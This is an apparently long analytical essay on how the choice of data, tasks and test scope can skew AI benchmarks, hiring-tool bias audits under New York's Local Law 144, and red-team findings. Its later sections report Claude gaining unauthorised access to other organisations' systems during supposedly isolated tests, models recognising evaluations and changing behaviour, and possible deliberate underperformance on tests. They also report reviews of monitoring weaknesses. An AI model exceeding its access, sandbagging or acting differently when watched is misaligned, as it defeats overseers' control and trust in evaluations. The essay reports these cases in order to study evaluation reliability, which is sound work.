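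By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. To investigate the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

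The 59.4% represents 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, and those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks, which were presumably less likely to have tests that reject correct work, so the 59.4% should not be applied to them. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate for the whole benchmark at 5–10%.

An audit that checks only failures can find good solutions that were wrongly rejected, but not bad ones that were wrongly accepted. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests wrongly rejected ten good solutions and wrongly accepted ten bad ones. The mistakes cancel out, so 70 is the right score. An auditor who checks only the 30 failures will find the ten good solutions and raise the score to 80. If the auditor deletes those ten tasks instead, the score becomes 70 out of 90, or 78%. An auditor who corrects the grades of both failures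 and passes will find all twenty mistakes and keep the score at 70.

After finding 82 flawed tasks in its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. Deleting those tasks instead could have raised a model's score from 80.9% to as high as 97%, if all the tasks it solved were among those that remained.

OpenAI had also found evidence that some passes were undeserved. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions, so they had probably seen them in training. One problem therefore lowered scores on the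 benchmark while this one raised them, and nobody knows the net effect for any particular model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited it too. This time reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem they cited most often was that the tests checked too little. An automated review in which a human made the final decision found this problem in only 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

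OpenAI helped make a benchmark on which it competed, decided which of the benchmark's tasks to re-examine, and argued for retiring it. Each decision could have favoured the company, but the published reasons for them are strong, and the contamination OpenAI reported also affected its own model. Proving that the selection favoured OpenAI would require rival models' scores on the tasks it discarded or did not re-examine.

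### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that some companies tested many versions of a model on the site before releasing one. They collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and looked for models without a public identity. They attributed 27 of these to Meta, all in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. They found another 16 Meta models on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the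 leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so they could show that Meta was able to choose among many results, but not that it published the highest one or how much it gained. They tried to estimate the possible gain in two other ways.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated how much a developer could gain by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from twenty, so neither figure is a safe guide. LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard site, objected to the method in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the gain depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the versions'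 scores would vary, and that this assumption did not come from the site's data.

In an experiment on the site itself, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

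LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. The intervals were roughly ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

LMArena's own simulation gave a smaller bonus, about 11 points for the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. The two estimates are compatible because more votes mean less noise. With 1,000 votes per model, the bonus in LMArena's simulation would be about 19 points.

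The organisation had two better arguments. The first is that people keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes do not share the luck that helped the model get chosen. If luck gave a model a bonus of 11 points from 3,000 early votes, another 3,000 votes will reduce the bonus to about 5.5. *Feedback on Figure 7* sets out the second argument, which applies when versions really differ in quality. A company that uses the site to find and release its best version has made a better product, at least in the eyes of the site's voters, and deserves the higher score.

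LMArena also denied that it had favoured large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could use them, and Cohere had tested nine such models in early 2025. It added that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought this missed the main point, which was that a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score, and the public would learn nothing about the others.

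Meta's public leaderboard entry for Llama 4 is better documented than its private tests. Meta customised the version it entered to appeal to human voters, so the score was a poor guide to the different version that people could download. Willison (2025) reproduces the leaderboard site's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, although Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. The statement does not establish whether Meta meant to mislead anyone.

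The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. In its reply to the paper, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under its September 2025 policy, it began to mark the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary, however many versions the company had tested, but it replaced the figure of 2,000 with "enough fresh votes".

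As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also requires companies that want a score at launch, before the model is generally available, to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If it differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. This rule addresses the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4.

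Companies may still choose among private results. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Arena's more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* includes neither rule. Developers can test several versions anonymously, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before it has collected enough votes for a stable score. But once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it finishes the test and publishes the score.

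### OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly secret. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set held back for checking. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on this material.

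When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. Epoch AI used a later version of the benchmark with 290 problems, while OpenAI had used an early version with 180. OpenAI had also said the previous December that its result took an unusually large amount of computing, and the released model may not have been the one it tested then.

The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later version contained all 180 problems, and the released o3 solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. Epoch AI's result was lower, so differences in the model, computing or tools probably mattered too.

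OpenAI's own later figure supports this. In its detailed results for GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI listed o3 at 15.8% on FrontierMath, using only a Python tool, and GPT-5 at 26.3%. Buyers of o3 therefore could not expect the performance reported in the December headline. OpenAI had access to the problems and could have trained or tuned a model on them, but the gap between the scores is not evidence that it did. A model trained on the answers should have kept much of its advantage when Epoch AI tested it on a set that included the same problems.

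## How can the choice of data favour the company under audit?

A bias audit of a hiring tool measures how the tool treated applicants, so the result depends on whose records the auditor receives. New York City requires such audits under Local Law 144, one of the first laws of its kind, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit, but they and their software vendors have a lot of freedom to choose the data.

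### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. Under this four-fifths rule, a tool that advances 50% of men should advance at least 40% of women. The agencies use it as a rule of thumb, not as the legal definition of discrimination.

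An employer with few applicants can fall below 0.80 by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a low ratio as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. They calculate

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96.

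Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. In one of the city's own examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer that published that figure would have met the audit requirement.

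Employers still have a reason to want a high ratio. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to specify that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that using a tool is legally risky when the data show such an effect.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have all 20 of the highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that interviews only the top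 20 will meet no women.

### Who chooses the records

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from one or more employers' real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' records only if it also gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

The city sets no minimum for the employer's share of the pooled records, and the employers in a pool need not be hiring for similar jobs. An audit may also be limited to one region or period, as long as the summary explains the data. The city's guidance adds that the summary should explain why the data was limited.

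If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can include invented applicants. The city has not defined "statistically significant" for these audits or set standards for test data. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

These rules allow many different pools of data. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer with three years of sufficient records may use them alone or combine them with records from other employers. If nine other employers use the same tool, there are 512 possible pools that include the first employer's records, even without narrowing the dates or regions. The rules do not require anyone to choose a pool before seeing its impact ratios.

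Some audits may use data that have little to do with New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that the mix of groups in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants came from elsewhere. They recommend that the city accept only records from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. Both work for Eticas, which sells auditing software.

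### How pooling can hide a disparity

Suppose two employers use the same tool, and both select women at 70% of the rate for men.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer 2 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 80 of 400 (20%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 1.05 |

In the pooled data, women have the higher selection rate, so the lowest impact ratio is now men's, at 20% divided by 21%, or 0.95, which is well above 0.80. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that exists in every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined.

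It happens here because three quarters of the men applied to employer 2, which rejects almost everyone, but only half of the women did. If the women had applied to the two employers in the same proportions as the men, their pooled selection rate would have been 14%, and the ratio would again have been 0.70.

At employer 1, the gap between men and women has a *z* of 2.15, so it counts as adverse impact under both the ratio test and the significance test. At employer 2, the *z* is only 0.90 because so few people were selected. Employer 1 could still publish the pooled audit because it gave the auditor its records.

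Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. If employer 1 selected 50% of both sexes and employer 2 selected 10% of both, the pooled selection rates for the same applicants would be 20% for men and 30% for women, giving men an impact ratio of 0.67. Pooling therefore does not always improve a vendor's result, but a vendor that can calculate the ratios in advance can choose to pool when it helps.

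Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling applications had hidden real disparities. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The employers all used software from pymetrics that recommends applicants based on how they play a set of online games. Across all applications from people who reported their race, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics researchers had earlier pooled applications in the same way and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

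When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, however, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants showed adverse impact against them. A correction for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions reduced this to 82, or 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions. Even grouping the positions into broad occupations, such as management or sales, hid almost all of these disparities.

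Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, though they note that this may conflict with the city's example of a vendor pooling data from several employers. But many positions attract too few applicants for this. More than half of the positions in their study had too little data to analyse Black applicants separately. Pooling gives a small employer at least some evidence about a tool, so the practical remedy is to publish separate ratios wherever the numbers allow and to state which employers and jobs were pooled.

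### Small groups and missing information

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving it out.

The city's example of a pooled audit covers 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Because these women are 0.7% of the data, the auditor could omit their ratio, and the lowest one left in the table would be 0.806. There is a statistical argument for omitting it, because one more successful applicant would have raised it to 0.90.

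Under the 2% rule, some groups may never get a ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino used census data to show that Native American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander New Yorkers all fall below 2% of the city's population, as do men and women of two or more races when counted separately. They want the city to abolish the rule. The percentage is calculated from the audit's data, not the city's population, so the choice of records also affects which groups fall below 2%.

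Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much these missing answers could matter. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to be in a group, and *x* people did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

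The lower limit assumes that all the unknown people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

In the city's pooled example, 250 people are unknown. In the worst case, the ratio for women would fall from the reported 0.98 to 0.81, and the ratio for Black applicants, a smaller group, would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. The missing records could therefore change the verdict for Black applicants but not for women.

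Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, that share fell to 28%.

### What an audit with incomplete data should disclose

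*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine disclosures for a broader kind of audit, in which the auditor compares several methods of making a model fairer and recommends one.

| Field | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Every method the auditor could have recommended |
| Criterion and margin | The rule for choosing a method, including how much accuracy it may lose and how to break ties |
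| Equivalence class | Which methods make identical predictions with the available data |
| Seed floor | How often the recommendation changes when the auditor repeats the audit with complete data and a different seed |
| Realized availability | How much demographic information the auditor had, and how many people were unknown |
| Missingness mechanism | Whether information is missing at random or more often for some groups |
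| Intersectional gaps | Differences between combined groups, such as Black women and white men |
| Worst-group accuracy | The model's accuracy for the group it serves worst |
| Worst-cell identity | Which group that is, and how often it changes between runs |

To show why the seed floor matters, Tomar took US census survey data and hid some people's race and sex. This changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, which sounds like serious damage from missing data. But repeating the audit with complete data and a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. (The new seed also changed which people were in the sample, so the second figure includes more than the randomness of the method.)

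Tomar thinks New York City's rules already largely cover realized availability, intersectional gaps and worst-group accuracy. The claim about worst-group accuracy is generous, because the city requires selection rates, not a measure of accuracy. Tomar knows of no standard that covers the equivalence class, the seed floor or the identity of the worst-off group.

All nine fields concern the data and methods the auditor had, so they would not reveal that a company had withheld the records of one employer or one bad year. For that, it would be more useful for auditors to explain in detail how they obtained the data and how the data were combined or filtered, as Gerchick and colleagues propose.

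### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The rest did not make clear which kind they used.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In one audit, a standard random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so they differed between groups only by chance, however the real tool behaved. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

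Readers often could not tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that had published the audit, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published reports with identical results on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the reports shared the same analyses. For tools audited in both 2023 and 2024, some of the 2024 reports seemed to reuse the period covered in 2023, while others used newer records or a mixture of old and new.

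These practices would allow favourable selection, but not all the published results are favourable. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

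Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), so the results of any unpublished audits are unknown. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and some may not use AI hiring tools at all. But an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

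The city has done little to check those decisions. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know an employer used it.

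DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but the rules would still let employers choose among many sets of records.

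### Why auditors rely on company data

For most hiring tools, only the employer and the vendor have complete records. Outsiders can send fictitious applications to employers and count the replies, as economists have done with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. This method shows how employers respond, but not what part a particular tool played or how it treated real applicants.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Job applications contain personal information, and the software may be a trade secret. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that wider access creates security risks and that auditors have limited money and expertise. They recommend that auditors be able at least to submit their own inputs and see the tool's outputs. An auditor could then test invented applicants without seeing the code, but would still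 need the company's records to learn how the tool affected real ones.

The main argument for letting the company do even more of the work is that it costs less. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, favour a system in which the company runs the tests and an outside auditor checks the evidence. This avoids duplicated effort when a company already has an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests may find it hard to judge their own work impartially. Several of them work for BABL AI, which sells such audits. They accept that having the auditor run the tests protects better against rubber-stamping.

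The pymetrics study shows that a company's data can reveal its own problems under the right contract terms. The vendor supplied the records, but its contract gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) used five years of records from Barcelona's city employment service to examine seven stages of recruitment, including decisions by staff and employers. New York, by contrast, requires an audit of only the tool, so the audit may not show bias that a recruiter introduces after the tool makes its recommendation.

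Even researchers who have good terms can receive incomplete data. Facebook gave researchers a large dataset on how people interacted with links and posts, supposedly covering all its US users. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had apologised for leaving out about half of them. The missing users were those whose political leanings Facebook could not determine from their activity. Studies based on the dataset therefore risked describing the more politically engaged half of users as if they were everyone.

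Facebook blamed a technical error, and there is no public evidence that it left the users out deliberately. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published separately. Without that second source, the researchers might have gone on using the incomplete data, because the records could look consistent with one another.

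Testing statistically whether a sample is representative requires some outside information about the full set of records, which auditors of hiring tools seldom have. Assigning auditors at random would not by itself give them the missing records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and examine them in depth, running each system with its developers to verify the data. A company could still submit a favourable selection, but it would risk having to explain the records it had left out.

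## How does the scope given to a red team shape what it finds?

Ahmad and colleagues describe how outside testers trying the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A team that could only type to the model would have missed this fault, no matter how long it tested.

The scope of an exercise combines at least eight choices.

| Choice | Typical options | What a narrow choice can miss |
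|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity, medicine, elections, privacy | Any failure in an area left off the list |
| System version | Early snapshot, nearly finished model, released product | Faults that later training or new features introduce |
| Safeguards | On or off | If on, what the model could do without them; if off, whether they work |
| Access | Chat window, programming interface, internal documents and staff | Faults that appear only in large automated tests or in company records |
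| Tools | Web browsing, running code, making purchases | Harm that a model can do only by acting |
| Time | Hours, weeks or months | Faults that take a long time to find |
| Testers | Scientists, security specialists, speakers of particular languages | Faults that the testers cannot recognise |
| Publication | Full results, a summary or nothing | For readers, whatever the developer withholds |

### What OpenAI decides, and why

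OpenAI makes most of these choices for its own exercises. Its staff pick the risk areas by considering who might be harmed, by whom and how. They give weight to areas where they expect a new model to be more capable or where earlier models caused problems, and to the ways people are likely to use the product.

A developer that follows this method sends testers to areas where problems seem likely, which is the opposite of favourable selection. But staff who have seen early results could use them to steer testers away from a weak spot. Readers could check for this more easily if they knew which areas the company had considered and rejected. Ahmad and colleagues' suggested list of what developers might disclose includes the versions tested, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some example findings, but not rejected areas.

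Choosing which version of a model to test involves a trade-off. Testing before safeguards are added shows the underlying risk early enough for the developer to act on it. But the model can be hard to use at that stage and may not show all its later capabilities, and the results may be out of date by release. Testing with safeguards on gives a better picture of the product, although some protections, such as account monitoring, may still be missing. Only the released product has all of them, and by then the public is using it. A developer that tests only one version therefore seldom learns both how dangerous the model is and how well the product is protected.

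OpenAI also chooses how testers reach the model. A programming interface lets them send requests automatically, while the consumer product shows them what ordinary users will experience. The company often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for unfamiliar risks. In more structured exercises, it may specify the areas to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the findings.

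After the exercise, OpenAI's staff decide which of the reported examples break its policies. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Testers and the company can disagree about what is acceptable, so the company's count of violations may omit a problem that a tester considers serious.

The scope can also affect later tests. OpenAI turns some red-team findings into automated evaluations that it can repeat on future models with little effort. For DALL-E 3, it did this for selected subjects, starting from the testers' requests. If the red team doesn't examine an area, there are no requests from which to build an evaluation this way.

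### Reasons for a narrow scope, and objections

Developers have security reasons to limit what testers can see. Details of a newly found weakness could help criminals, and testers with their own businesses or research projects could profit from early access. Red teaming is also expensive, and it can harm people who spend their days reading disturbing material. As models give more advanced answers about a science, fewer people can judge whether those answers are dangerous.

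A narrow scope allows more depth. A team with 600 hours can spend 50 hours on each of twelve areas or 300 hours on each of two. The second plan may uncover serious faults that the first would miss, but it leaves the other ten areas untested. Readers need to know which areas the team tested and how many hours it spent on each.

Earlier critics of red teaming objected that it lacked agreed standards and that in-house teams tended to use the developer's own categories of harm. Cotra (2026) raises a related problem with outside evaluation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An outsider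 who checks only those claims is therefore working within a scope the company has set.

Cotra would prefer outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators' work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators. Cotra concedes that limited staff time and the need to protect trade secrets rule out complete openness. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

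### What "no failures found" supports

Suppose testers pick *n* uses of a system at random, independently of one another, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that people use a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day and still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

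The bound applies only to the uses from which the testers drew their sample. If the scope covers a share *c* of all use, the test does not limit the failure rate in the rest, which could in principle be 100%. The bound for all use is then

*c* × 3/*n* + (1 − *c*)

If the 3,000 trials came from a scope that covers 80% of use, the bound for all use is 0.08% + 20%, or about 20%. Running a hundred times as many trials within the same scope would barely change it. If the testers had drawn their original 3,000 trials from all use, the bound would have been 0.1%.

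In most cases 20% is far too pessimistic, because a system that works well on four fifths of its uses is unlikely to fail on all the others. An evaluator might assume that the failure rate outside the scope is at most 1%, ten times the bound inside it, which would make the overall bound 0.28%. That assumption may be sensible, but the evaluator should state it because it comes from judgement of the system, not from the trials.

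The trials also have to be independent. If testers wrote 30 requests and tried 100 variants of each, they could report 3,000 trials. But if all the variants of a request succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

Anthropic missed an incident in 2026 because of a gap in coverage. After learning that its model Claude could sometimes reach the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated, it searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) from tests where it thought this might have happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

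The company had overlooked another set of transcripts of runs with internet access. It found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident that a more careful reading of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, with signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, though it would miss an incident with none of the signs used by the filter.

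### Why deliberate attacks are different

Red teamers try to make a system fail, so their attempts are not a random sample of how people use it. As a result, 3/*n* can be too high or too low, depending on whose behaviour the reader is worried about.

The upper bound that red-teaming gives for the failure rate is often too high for ordinary users. If a skilled tester's attempts are ten times as likely to cause a failure as ordinary requests, 3,000 attempts without a failure imply a bound of 0.01% for ordinary use. But the real factor is usually unknown, and for some faults it may be less than one. A security specialist looking for ways to misuse a chatbot might never ask an everyday medical question that the chatbot answers badly.

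The figure can be much too low for determined attackers, partly because they have more time. The same formula works for hours. If 50 testers spend 20 hours each and find nothing, the upper bound is 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. Attackers who spend 100,000 hours after the release could then expect to make as many as 300 discoveries, even if they are no more skilled than the testers. They can also share what they find, and once a working method is public, the failure rate among people who use it may be close to 100%, whatever the red team reported.

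Some models may also notice that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found models recognising evaluations and changing their behaviour in some scenarios. The company also warned that a model could deliberately perform worse on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model behaves differently under test, more tests of the same kind cannot establish a limit on what it does elsewhere. Anthropic is trying to make its evaluations more realistic but says its ways of measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

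When a red team finds nothing, the safest conclusion is that the team did not find a failure with the access and time it had. How strongly this suggests that the system has no failures depends on the team's skill. The evidence would be stronger if the same team, under the same conditions, had found most of the faults deliberately planted in the system beforehand.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

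Outside reviewers of a company's safety evidence face similar limits, even if they never test a model themselves. A long section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

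Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

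The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because the safeguards or training had made them safe. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk.

After seeing the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in METR's judgement the public version gave too favourable a picture. This does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples to make its monitoring look better, since publishing details of gaps in monitoring could also be dangerous. Outsiders cannot judge how much difference the examples made, because they still cannot see them.

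A reader told only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would also not know how soon the conclusion could become outdated. Good safeguards might protect people from next year's models too, but an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it published its review of another section of Anthropic's previous risk report. That section covered whether models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Part of Anthropic's case was a small survey about how people used the model, and the survey's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

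### How access and publication terms differ

METR had much better access when it studied automated research again in the autumn. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company's AI development, as measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

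METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews of the August report covered different subjects, so comparing them does not cleanly show what better access achieves. Still, METR could question a specific threshold in this review, whereas in October it could mostly say that the evidence was too limited.

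The public saw much less of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown other developers how to speed up, which would have increased the risks that worried METR.

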